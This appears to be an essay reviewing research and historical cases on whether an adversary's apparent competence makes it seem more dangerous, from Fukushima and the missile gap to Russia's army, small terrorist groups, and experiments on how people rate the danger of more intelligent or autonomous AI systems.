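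The finding seems to extend to companies. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarise earlier research on organisations, which found that moral failures damage trust more than failures of performance do, and that apologies repair less of the damage. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, tested responses from a company accused of corruption. The company kept more trust by denying the charge than by apologising, even when the evidence against it was strong. Researchers on crisis communication generally recommend an apology, but that advice may suit errors better than corruption.

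These studies measured trust in someone already under suspicion, not how dangerous people thought the company was. Corruption in a company's contracts also does not necessarily make its factories less safe.

### Could not or would not: Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had built its defences for a wave of about six metres, and this one was more than twice as high.

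One explanation is that TEPCO could not have prevented the Fukushima accident with the knowledge it had. The earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan, and most seismologists had not expected one of that size there. On this view, TEPCO misjudged an unfamiliar hazard, and the remedy is better science and higher seawalls.

The other explanation is that TEPCO was unwilling to prevent the Fukushima accident. In 2008 its staff calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site. The company treated the figure as hypothetical and asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made, blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators, and attributed it to these institutions rather than to the competence of any individual. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives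 to pay damages for failing to act, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order because it found that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

If the commission was right, TEPCO's conduct falls between a blunder and deliberate harm. The company did not intend a meltdown or accept one as a certain result of saving money, but it did accept a risk it had reason to think was real. A more skilful crew could have limited the damage on the day, but more skill would not have led the company to build the wall.

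People far from Japan may have chosen a third explanation and blamed nature. *Devil's bargain*, a report by the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee, says Pidgeon was puzzled that supporters of nuclear power in the UK and the United States were still as numerous as opponents. He suggested that the accident seemed far away, that people put it down mainly to an overwhelming natural disaster, or that they still cared about climate change and energy security. The polls measured support for nuclear power, not blame, so they can't show which of these is right. If people did blame the tsunami, they had little reason to think worse of British operators, whose reactors face no comparable waves.

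Visschers and Siegrist, cited by Pauer and colleagues, measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima accident and found that it predicted the public's later responses to the risk. Because trust was measured first, the accident cannot have caused it, which removes one of the doubts about ordinary surveys. Some older attitude, such as general support for industry, could still explain both the trust and the later responses.

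### Skill at concealment

In 2002, nine years before the tsunami, TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety inspection records at its nuclear plants. Falsifying records damages trust in an organisation's values and also removes the grounds for confidence in its ability, because that confidence is based on the records.

Suppose one plant has 10 dangerous faults in a year and reports 9 of them, while another has 30 and reports 6. Someone who reads only the reports will think the second plant is safer, though it has three times as many faults. A plant looks safer when its managers are better at hiding faults. When the public finds out, the plant's years of good results stop being evidence of competence, and people who relied on them have almost no information left to judge it by.

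An operator's ability therefore becomes alarming when it helps the organisation escape scrutiny. Skilled lawyers, engineers who know what an inspector will check, and a persuasive press office all add to a company's competence, but they don't make a reactor safer. In Fuoli and colleagues' experiment, the company that denied the corruption kept trust it had probably not earned, which suggests that such skills can work. After the meltdowns, TEPCO's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown", and the company did not admit this until 2016.

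None of the studies varied how well an organisation hid its mistakes, so it is uncertain how much people worry about this before a scandal. White and Johnson's results give some reason to think they do worry, because openness, as well as skill and caution, increased trust. An inspector who can enter a plant unannounced and look for faults makes the public less dependent on the company's honesty, but only if he understands the machinery well enough to notice what its engineers have hidden.

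## Historical cases of adversaries thought stronger or weaker than they were

An adversary can seem more competent than it is even when it conceals nothing. In 1968 the political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesised that governments see other states' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Coordination makes an army or ministry more effective, so a government that overestimates an adversary's coordination will also overrate its competence.

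Jervis attributes the mistake largely to unfamiliarity. A minister knows that his own government's policy was a compromise, that two departments misunderstood each other, and that an official abroad ignored his instructions. He sees only a foreign government's finished policy, so the simplest explanation is that somebody planned it. He accepts this explanation even though he knows it would not fit his own government.

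Jervis's examples include a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Agents of both countries on the islands behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to reach a settlement. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. Jervis also cites research on labour disputes, in which unions and managers may each wrongly believe that the other side's head office is in control, and on the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined, so at least one party was wrong.

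He adds that a government harmed by another's action tends to believe the harm was deliberate. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit what they bombed. This failed partly because neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither realised what its raids were doing on the ground. A government that mistakes a stray bomb for an aimed one raises both estimates in Singer's formula, because the enemy seems more hostile and more accurate.

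These examples illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it, because Jervis did not count the cases in which a government thought a rival more disorganised than it was. He also did not think that adversaries always seem stronger than they are. According to *War and misperception*, adambrown.info's reading notes on his 1988 essay, he argued that war is most likely when a state overestimates a rival's hostility but underestimates its capabilities.

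### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They lowered their estimates over the next two years, but the estimates were still far too high. The table shows their projections from February 1960, a dissent by the Air Force's head of intelligence, and the actual numbers, as given in Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history.

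| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The missile itself was powerful and did well in tests, so the analysts had not overrated it. But it was cumbersome, and American intelligence later concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists what the satellites implied about Soviet science among the influences on the estimates. Many Americans took the Soviets' real skill at building rockets as a sign that they would soon have a large number of them.

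In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. A year later nobody had identified an ICBM launch site. The analysts reasoned, fairly, that they could not watch so vast a country closely enough for this to prove anything, but as a result, finding nothing did little to lower their estimate. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, the senior analyst Sherman Kent wrote that the evidence was so poor that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers because the weapon was too dangerous to leave out.

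The talking paper adds that the analysts expected a smooth build-up that never happened, the kind of error Jervis described. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), published in the State Department's historical document series Foreign Relations of the United States, records that the first Soviet ICBM was deployed on only four launchers at one site. The Soviet Union also interrupted its building programme in 1962, apparently because of technical trouble with later models.

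Analysts also based much of their estimate of Soviet capability on their beliefs about Soviet intent. The Air Force's head of intelligence thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, while the joint estimate assumed it wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if it expected one. Both drew on the same scant evidence about launchers, but the Air Force's head of intelligence, who assumed the more ambitious goal, expected more of them.

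In September 1961, after new intelligence had identified the first launch sites, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also in Foreign Relations of the United States, cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force still believed that there were about 50 and would be about 250 by mid-1963. The same document confirmed earlier estimates that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. So the Soviet Union could build missiles in quantity, as the Americans had feared, but most of those it had built could not reach America. Its few ICBMs were still enough to threaten a number of American cities.

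### Russia's army before and after February 2022

American analysts made a different mistake about Russia in 2022. They correctly expected it to attack Ukraine, but many badly overrated its army. Baltic Sentinel's *What the West Got Wrong About the Russia-Ukraine War* recalls forecasts that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours. Ukrainian forces held the city, and the Russians retreated within weeks.

Cohen and O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), call the forecasts of a quick Russian victory a large analytic failure and object to their certainty as much as to their content. They add that some analysts had for years argued publicly against arming Ukraine because Russia would win too quickly for the weapons to matter. Believing that an adversary is overwhelmingly competent can thus discourage people from preparing to resist it, even though they consider it more dangerous.

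The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) disputes the charge, pointing out that Cohen and O'Brien are military historians rather than specialists on Russia, and that wars are hard to predict. A single outcome is also weak evidence against a cautious forecast. An analyst who gives Russia an 80% chance of a quick victory should expect to be wrong one time in five, so Russia's failure to win quickly counts against him much less than against an analyst who was 99% sure.

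Some of the reasons for the mistake resemble the problems at TEPCO. One participant in a discussion among defence analysts (Center for a New American Security, 2022) lists corruption and falsified reports inside the Russian forces, which would have made the army look better on paper than it was. He also says that the invasion's planners ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises and did not provide for a single overall commander. Analysts who had studied the doctrine expected the army to follow it, and so assumed more coordination than existed, as Jervis would have predicted.

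If competence makes an adversary frightening, Russia should have seemed less threatening once its army had failed. Two American polling series are relevant to this prediction. The Pew Research Center asks whether Russia is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, which is mainly a question about intent. Gallup asks whether Russia's military power is a critical threat to US vital interests, which also involves capability. The figures come from *Americans Have Become Less Confident in Trump's Decision-Making on Ukraine* (Fagan, Gubbala and Miner, 2026), Stars and Stripes (2025) and Gallup (2024).

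| Date of poll | Russia is an enemy (Pew) | Russia's military power is a critical threat (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | – | 44% |
| Early 2022, before the invasion | 41% | 59% |
| March 2022 | 70% | – |
| February 2023 | – | 51% |
| February to April 2024 | 61% | 50% |
| March 2025 | 50% | – |
| January 2026 | 51% | – |

The share of Americans calling Russia an enemy rose by 29 points while its army was failing outside Kyiv. Invading a neighbour is strong evidence of hostile intent, even if the invasion goes badly. But a year later, Gallup's measure of the perceived threat from Russia's military power had fallen by 8 points, and the share who considered that power unimportant had doubled from 6% to 12%. Younis connects the decline with Russia's setbacks in Ukraine (*In U.S., Cyberdisruption Most Critical Threat*, 2023). That would fit the experiments in which news of an enemy's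 losses made people imagine him as smaller.

However, the earlier poll may have caught a moment of unusual alarm. Gallup (2022) conducted it from 1 to 17 February, just before the invasion, when Russian troops were already massed around Ukraine. In 2023, after Russia's military failures, 51% of Americans still saw its military power as a critical threat, 7 points more than in 2021, a year before the invasion. Answers about military power also seem to depend on a country's conduct. The share seeing a critical threat rose from 32% in February 2014 to 49% a year later, after Russia had annexed Crimea. Russia's forces had not grown nearly that much, although the speed of the operation may have made them look more capable.

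A drop in an adversary's perceived capability can be offset by a rise in its perceived hostility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone put Russia's capability at 0.8 and its hostile intent at 0.5 before the war. Multiplying the two gives a perceived threat of 0.40. A year later, the same person puts capability at 0.6 and intent at 0.7, for a threat of 0.42. A pollster who asked only about the overall threat would find almost no change, even though the respondent now thought the army was much weaker and the government much more hostile.

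Later changes in the Pew figures had little to do with the army's skill. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans calling Russia an enemy rose from 39% just before the invasion to 69% soon after it. By 2025 it had fallen back to 40%, while 62% of Democrats still called Russia an enemy. Both groups had watched the same army, and Stars and Stripes connects the decline among Republicans with President Trump's new policy towards Russia and Ukraine. By January 2026 the gap between the parties had narrowed from 22 points to 10, because more Republicans and fewer Democrats called Russia an enemy.

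The army's failures also do not easily explain the results of a survey covering the G7 group of large industrial democracies. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia drops from 2nd to 8th among top perceived threats in G7* (2026) reports that Russia rose from fourth to second place among perceived risks in 2024, two years after the retreat from Kyiv, and fell to eighth only in 2025. A rank can fall because people worry more about other things, but respondents in every country surveyed also rated the risk from Russia as less serious in 2025 than in 2024. They still rated it well above its 2021 level.

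None of these polls had separate questions about the strength of Russia's army and its government's intentions. *Assessing U.S. Vital National Security Interests* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rates each adversary's behaviour on one scale, starting at "benign", and its military capability on another. The foundation also cites a finding that Russian sabotage attacks in Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. A European who read about those attacks could reasonably have become more worried about Russia without thinking its army was any stronger.

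### Bunglers who did great harm

Russia remained dangerous partly because it was large and well armed. Small groups have few soldiers or weapons to make up for a lack of skill, so they are a better test of whether inept adversaries are harmless.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that tried for years to make chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the group's efforts, partly through interviews with senior members in a Tokyo prison. Much of what they learned showed the group's incompetence. According to Fox News, one member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned. An earlier gas attack was meant to kill the judges in a lawsuit against the cult. The wind changed, and the judges survived, but eight people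 in a nearby apartment building died.

Some of the cult's members had scientific training, so intelligence and education did not prevent these failures. The cult probably did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, which it may never have made in a deadly form. Danzig and his colleagues attribute its eventual success to persistence. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, likewise concludes that repeated failure did not deter the group. Danzig warned that such groups can look "almost laughable" while failing, and compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

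A short calculation shows why persistence can make up for a lack of skill. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A skilled group that succeeds half the time and tries once has a 50% chance of success. A clumsy group that succeeds only 5% of the time but tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who watched the clumsy group fail ten times in a row would be right to think it inept, but it could still do harm.

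The calculation assumes that nobody stops the group. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the police find out and end the effort, the clumsy group's chance of success over 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 33%. An inept adversary is therefore much more dangerous when nobody is watching it, which is one reason to keep watching a group that seems ridiculous.

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, reached a similar view of the militants who bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 and London's transport system in 2005. The attacks killed more than 240 people, but in *How Terrorists Learn*, a National Institute of Justice interview about his field research, Kenney describes their planning and execution as full of basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness". The militants got traffic fines and behaved suspiciously when police questioned them. They were also poor at learning from experience, partly because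 suicide bombers die with whatever they have learned. Kenney concludes that the evidence does not support media portrayals of a "superterrorist". People who see only the devastating result may infer that a mastermind planned it, much as Jervis's minister infers a plan behind a foreign policy.

The bombers did have some skills, however. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can learn from formal training, from the practical knowledge that comes with living somewhere. The London bombers had grown up in Britain and spoke English as natives, so they could move around the country without attracting police attention. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, but this only added to what they already knew. Anyone who judged them by their training would have greatly underestimated them.

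Kenney also thinks such sloppiness helps the police, because mistakes leave leads. His findings and Danzig's show that unskilled groups can kill many people, but not how often they do, because both men chose to study attackers who had succeeded at least once.

### Measured intelligence and offending

Criminologists, who can study whole populations instead of chosen cases, have repeatedly found that people with criminal records score lower on average on intelligence tests than people without them. The usual gap is about eight points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 (d ≈ 0.5). If people feared strangers in proportion to how likely those strangers were to commit a crime, they would find a high test score slightly reassuring.

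These records include only the people who were caught. Suppose 1% of clever people and 1% of everyone else commit crimes, but the police catch 20% of the clever offenders and 50% of the others. The recorded crime rate will then be 0.2% among clever people and 0.5% among the rest, though the true rates are equal.

Researchers have tried to get round this by asking people about offences the police never discovered. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva did so in New Zealand in the 1980s, with young people who had been studied since early childhood. Those who admitted offences unknown to the police scored about the same on intelligence tests as those the police knew about, and both groups scored lower than those who had not offended. So differences in getting caught don't seem to explain the whole gap. But the study covered only adolescents, whose offences are mostly minor, so it left out successful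 adult criminals such as embezzlers. It also relied on participants' honesty, and someone clever enough to deceive the police might also deceive a researcher.

Intelligence tests do not measure skill at crime. People who do badly at school often have fewer ways to earn a living, which may lead some of them to offend. That would produce a negative correlation between test scores and offending even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's willingness to hurt others.

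Even a correlation free of these problems would describe how many people offend, not how much damage each offender does. Suppose a hypothetical country has a million people, 2% of whom are exceptionally able. One in a thousand of the able people offends, compared with one in a hundred of the rest.

| | People | Offenders | Damage per offender | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally able | 20,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
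| Everyone else | 980,000 | 9,800 | 10 | 98,000 |

Able people in this country are ten times less likely to offend, and only about one offender in 500 is able, but those few do slightly more than half of the damage. There are 490 ordinary offenders for each able one, so an able offender must do at least 490 times as much damage as an ordinary one. This demanding condition is easier to meet in fraud than in violence, because a large financial fraud can cost millions of times as much as a theft from a shop, while very few killers have hundreds of victims.

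Nobody can check the condition with the usual data. The most damaging offenders are so few that even a survey of ten thousand people will probably miss them, and the most successful may never appear in any record. Famous cases don't show whether it holds either, because reporters tend to call a criminal brilliant after learning how much he stole, without having seen an intelligence test score.

The 1993 World Trade Center bombing shows how much more dangerous one able person can make a group. According to *Stray Mutts Can Still Bite* (2016), an article from RANE, a company that sells security analysis, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had judged the group behind the bombing so inept that it posed little or no threat. Ramzi Yousef, an experienced terrorist, then came to New York and directed the same people in an attack that killed six, though his arrival probably changed the group's average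 ability very little.

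## Experiments that vary how intelligent an AI system appears

Psychologists can invent an AI system and tell participants how intelligent it is, whereas criminologists have to infer an offender's ability from his record. Unlike an offender or a rival state, the invented system has no past crimes, army or history of hostility, so participants have very little from which to guess its intentions. In some of these experiments, participants thought a more intelligent AI was more dangerous. In others, greater intelligence made no difference or made the AI seem slightly safer.

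### Robots that outperform people

Before chatbots were common, researchers studied the question with robots. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 311 Americans watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its engineer, while others saw a humanoid robot that was easy to tell from a person. Participants also heard either that the new robots could beat people at tasks such as tennis and chess, or only that they could perform these tasks.

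Participants who heard that the robots could outperform people thought robots a greater threat if they saw the android than if they saw the humanoid. They worried more about human jobs, safety, resources and uniqueness. When participants weren't told that the robots could outperform people, the robot's appearance made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people to see a highly capable, human-looking machine as a competitor, much as some American students felt threatened by Asian Americans they considered able and hard-working. But the android and the humanoid supposedly had the same abilities, so the result shows that appearance matters when a robot outperforms people, without showing how much ability alone adds to the threat.

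Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied robots' *autonomy*, meaning how far they act without human direction. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, summarise such research as finding that describing a robot as autonomous makes it seem a greater threat to people's safety, resources and identity, and increases support for halting robotics research. An autonomous robot need not be intelligent, but people may find it hard to imagine a highly capable robot that acts only on instructions. An experiment that varies an AI's intelligence may therefore also change how autonomous it seems.

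### How extra intelligence changed the danger ratings

Myers and Everett (2026) varied intelligence more directly in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* They ran nine studies, which they describe as preregistered, with 3,895 British adults recruited online. In most of the studies, participants read about an AI and rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous it was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

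The first four studies were pilots. In Pilot A, participants read what experts supposedly predicted for AI in general. Those who read that AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human rated its danger at 5.08, compared with 4.05 for those who read that it would not match human intelligence in the near future (d = 0.70).

In Pilot C, participants rated an invented system called OmegaAI, which was comparable to ChatGPT. They then read that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent" and rated it again. Its danger rating rose from 4.06 to 4.89. In Pilot D, OmegaAI started out more basic, and the breakthrough also made it "a real autonomous agent". Its danger rating rose from 3.92 to 4.81, but autonomy may have caused part of that increase.

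The effect in Pilot C has a d of about 0.53 if calculated as in Pilot A, by dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings. Myers and Everett instead divided by the standard deviation of each person's change, which is smaller because people who rate the same AI twice give related answers. This gives the d of 0.80 they report and makes the effect look larger than in Pilot A.

Pilot B's result was in the opposite direction. Some participants read that OmegaAI had found a promising vaccine in minutes, and others read that it had failed and suggested proteins that do not exist. The successful AI seemed slightly less dangerous (4.07 compared with 4.39, d = 0.22), but the evidence for this is weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 1.0, meaning they fit both equally well. The stories also mixed ability with a good outcome, as the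 1998 stories by Wojciszke and colleagues did. Myers and Everett recognised this problem and described intelligence in general terms in the later studies.

The five later studies included a man called Tom to compare judgements of AI with judgements of a human. In Studies 1a and 2a, each participant read about either Tom or OmegaAI and was told that experts had tested his or its intelligence and found it to be very low or extremely high. In Studies 1b and 2b, participants read that Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence and gave a rating, then rated him or it again after reading that a breakthrough had led to superhuman intelligence. Tom's breakthrough was a pill. Studies 2a and 2b defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is the same as competence.

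The table gives the average danger ratings from the eight studies that used the scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | AI, less intelligent | AI, more intelligent | Human, less intelligent | Human, more intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 4.05 | 5.08 | – | – |
| Pilot B | 4.39 | 4.07 | – | – |
| Pilot C | 4.06 | 4.89 | – | – |
| Pilot D | 3.92 | 4.81 | – | – |
| Study 1a | 4.38 | 4.39 | 3.18 | 3.40 |
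| Study 1b | 4.49 | 4.51 | 3.34 | 3.98 |
| Study 2a | 4.60 | 4.49 | 3.65 | 4.10 |
| Study 2b | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

In Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, OmegaAI's intelligence made almost no difference to how dangerous it seemed. In Study 2b, OmegaAI seemed slightly safer after the breakthrough, but the Bayes factor was again about 1.

Tom seemed more dangerous when he was more intelligent, and the difference was statistically significant in every study except 1a. The article's discussion describes higher intelligence as reducing fear of humans, but the tables show the opposite. The pill may explain part of the increase in Studies 1b and 2b. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Koverola and colleagues (2022) in which people associated immorality with superhuman mental ability gained through brain technology. But the clever Tom also seemed more dangerous than the slow one in Study 2a, which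 had no pill.

Participants always saw OmegaAI, an AI system, as more dangerous than Tom, a man, but the gap was smaller when both were more intelligent. In Study 2b, it shrank from 1.35 points when both were slow-witted to 0.44 when both were intelligent.

### Inferring good intentions from intelligence

Myers and Everett cite research by McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) as evidence that people form impressions of warmth and competence in artificial agents, as they do of one another. In all nine of their own studies, people inferred an AI's morality from its intelligence. In Study 1b, for example, participants read only that a breakthrough had made OmegaAI more intelligent, yet its morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54. The same change raised Tom's rating only from 3.99 to 4.22.

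An intelligent AI could seem more moral simply because it understands moral rules better. But a clever psychopath may understand those rules perfectly and not care about them. In Studies 2a and 2b, the researchers therefore asked separately about *moral competence*, such as knowing moral norms and predicting which actions will do harm, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and be fair. Only moral motivation concerns whether someone's intentions are good.

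In Study 2b, participants inferred both greater moral competence and greater moral motivation from greater intelligence. OmegaAI's rating rose from 2.22 to 4.73 for moral competence and from 2.76 to 4.51 for moral motivation. Tom's moral motivation rose about half as much, from 3.94 to 4.78. Participants had read that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, so they had no direct reason to think that OmegaAI's goals had improved. Their answers did not fit well with what philosophers call the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

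Although greater intelligence improved the AI's moral reputation, participants in Study 1a still rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI only 3.49 for morality, below the middle of the scale, and thought it less moral than an average person.

People who infer morality from intelligence may also be roughly right about the AI systems now in use. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, and attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. Someone who credits the intelligence itself would therefore misjudge an equally capable model released without that training.

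The researchers argue that intelligence makes an AI seem more capable of harm but also better intentioned. In Singer's formula, these opposing effects on perceived danger can cancel out, much as a weaker army and a more hostile government nearly did in the earlier example about Russia.

Perceived morality affected danger ratings when the researchers varied it directly. In Study 1a, an AI with very low morality scored 4.69 for danger, and one with extremely high morality scored 4.01. The effect was much larger for Tom, whose score fell from 4.54 to 1.98. Even an extremely moral AI seemed more dangerous than a man known only to be very unintelligent (3.18). The researchers suggest that people imagine an immoral man as cruel, but an immoral machine as failing to understand right and wrong. If so, good intentions reduce the danger from a machine less than the danger from a man.

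In Pilot A, the participants who expected AI to surpass humans thought it both more dangerous and more trustworthy (3.80 compared with 3.26). These judgments are compatible, since a person can trust a navigation system because it is good at finding the way and still worry about what somebody could do with it.

### Asking directly about the change

Study 3 tested the proposed mechanism by asking 365 people how a breakthrough in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. They answered on sliders from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). Participants now stated the effect themselves, rather than rating the AI twice and having the researchers calculate the difference.

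| Expected change | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +19.5 | +19.2 |
| Moral motivation | +14.2 | +11.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +18.1 | +3.6 |
| Dangerousness | +12.8 | +4.2 |

Participants expected the intelligent OmegaAI to be better motivated, more trustworthy and more dangerous. Study 2b had used much the same story, but its danger ratings had fallen slightly. So people may say that intelligence makes an AI more dangerous when asked about the effect, yet not rate an intelligent AI as more dangerous than an unintelligent one.

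Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages hide. The standard deviation of the expected change in OmegaAI's dangerousness was 27.7, more than twice the average. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants expected the more intelligent AI to be less dangerous. A flat average in the earlier studies could likewise combine people who find intelligence alarming with people who find it reassuring.

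Myers and Everett then compared participants' answers and found that, holding expected moral competence constant, those who expected moral motivation to rise by an extra 10 points expected danger to rise by about 3.6 points less. Expected moral competence did not reliably predict expected danger. The mechanism predicts this, since knowing the rules protects people only if the AI is also inclined to follow them.

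However, the effect looks too small to cancel the rise in perceived danger. Participants expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to increase by about 14 points. If the relationship were causal, that increase would lower perceived danger by 0.36 × 14, or about 5 points. Perceived danger still rose by 13 points, so it would have risen by about 18 without the expected improvement in motivation. On this rough estimate, the expected improvement offset a little over a quarter of that 18-point rise.

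The relationship is also uncertain. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and not significant when the researchers analysed moral motivation without moral competence. It may not be causal, because people who already like AI might give hopeful answers to every question.

### Whether the weaker AI already seemed dangerous

The danger ratings could have stayed flat in the later studies because people already found the unintelligent AI alarming. A machine of "very low" intelligence may seem likely to cause harm by mistake. Raising its intelligence would make mistakes less likely but make it more able to cause serious harm. These two changes could cancel out even if nobody thought its intentions had improved, as they can in the earlier example of the able and inept agents.

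The table lists the eight studies in order of how much extra intelligence raised the AI's perceived morality. For Studies 2a and 2b, it uses moral motivation instead. The studies used different participants and descriptions, so comparing them cannot establish a cause.

| Study | Intelligence rating of the weaker AI | Danger rating of the weaker AI | Change in morality | Change in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
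| Pilot C | 4.92 | 4.06 | +0.24 | +0.83 |
| Pilot D | 2.93 | 3.92 | +0.44 | +0.89 |
| Pilot A | 4.21 | 4.05 | +0.63 | +1.03 |
| Pilot B | 3.60 | 4.39 | +0.93 | −0.32 |
| Study 1a | 2.25 | 4.38 | +0.94 | +0.01 |
| Study 1b | 2.35 | 4.49 | +1.11 | +0.02 |
| Study 2a | 2.16 | 4.60 | +1.26 | −0.11 |
| Study 2b | 2.29 | 4.68 | +1.75 | −0.37 |

The weaker AI's danger rating was at least 4.38 in every study where perceived danger did not rise with apparent intelligence, and at most 4.06 in the three pilots where it did. The failed vaccine designer in Pilot B was in the higher-rated group, which makes sense if people worry about blunders, because an AI that makes up proteins is plainly unreliable.

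A frightening starting point explains only about half of the difference between the pilots and the later studies. In Pilots A, C and D, average danger ratings rose from 4.01 for the weaker AI to 4.93 for the stronger one. In the four later studies, they fell from 4.54 to 4.43. The weaker AI therefore seemed about half a point more dangerous in the later studies than in those pilots, but the stronger AI seemed about half a point less dangerous, which a frightening starting point alone doesn't explain.

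Participants rated the stronger AI's intelligence between 5.77 and 6.25 in the later studies and between 5.18 and 6.13 in the three pilots, so they did not think it less intelligent in the later studies. Participants in Studies 1a and 2a each rated only one AI, so they could not have been keeping their ratings close to an earlier answer.

Pilot D also counts against the idea that low intelligence is alarming in itself. Its basic OmegaAI scored only 2.93 for intelligence, yet it had the lowest danger rating of all. Participants had read that it was no better than existing models and sometimes worse, so they may have thought of a familiar chatbot. Participants in the later studies read that experts had found very low intelligence "across all the tests", which sounds more like a defective product.

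The change in perceived morality distinguishes the studies equally well. Perceived danger rose only where extra intelligence raised perceived morality by less than 0.7 points. This supports the mechanism that Myers and Everett propose, but the comparison cannot separate it from the effect of how dangerous the AI seemed at first. The AI that initially seemed most dangerous, in Study 2b, also had the largest gain in perceived morality.

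The wording of the question may also affect people's answers. Participants in Pilot A judged whether AI was likely to "present a danger to us", and the other pilots used adapted versions of its questions. In the later studies, participants judged whether Tom or OmegaAI "would be dangerous". The word "us" may suggest humanity as a whole, and a faulty machine can be dangerous to the people who rely on it without endangering humanity. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the two wordings and asking separately about accidents and deliberate harm.

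### Giving an AI its own goals

An AI can also become more worrying without becoming better at its tasks. Pauketat and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, using a fictional assistant called Corion. Every version of Corion did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information, but the researchers varied its autonomy and its *sentience*, the capacity to sense and feel.

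The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and choose its own goals. After a breeze cooled the room, this Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody needed another calculation. The sentient Corion enjoyed the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt nothing. Participants then read about Corion's working day, in which its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

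Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about how harmful AI is in general, including one that robots and AIs may harm future generations. They also rated their support for banning certain advanced technologies. The first experiment varied autonomy, the second varied sentience, and the third and fourth varied both.

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in each experiment that varied it. Corion showed no hostility and its new goal was to learn about the weather, so participants may have worried about the independence itself. In Singer's terms, when an AI chooses its own goals, its future intent is harder to predict, even if its present intent is harmless.

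The description had a small effect on perceived harm. In the first experiment, it raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, but raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28). The third and fourth experiments had larger samples, and their published statistics imply d values of about 0.24 and 0.11.

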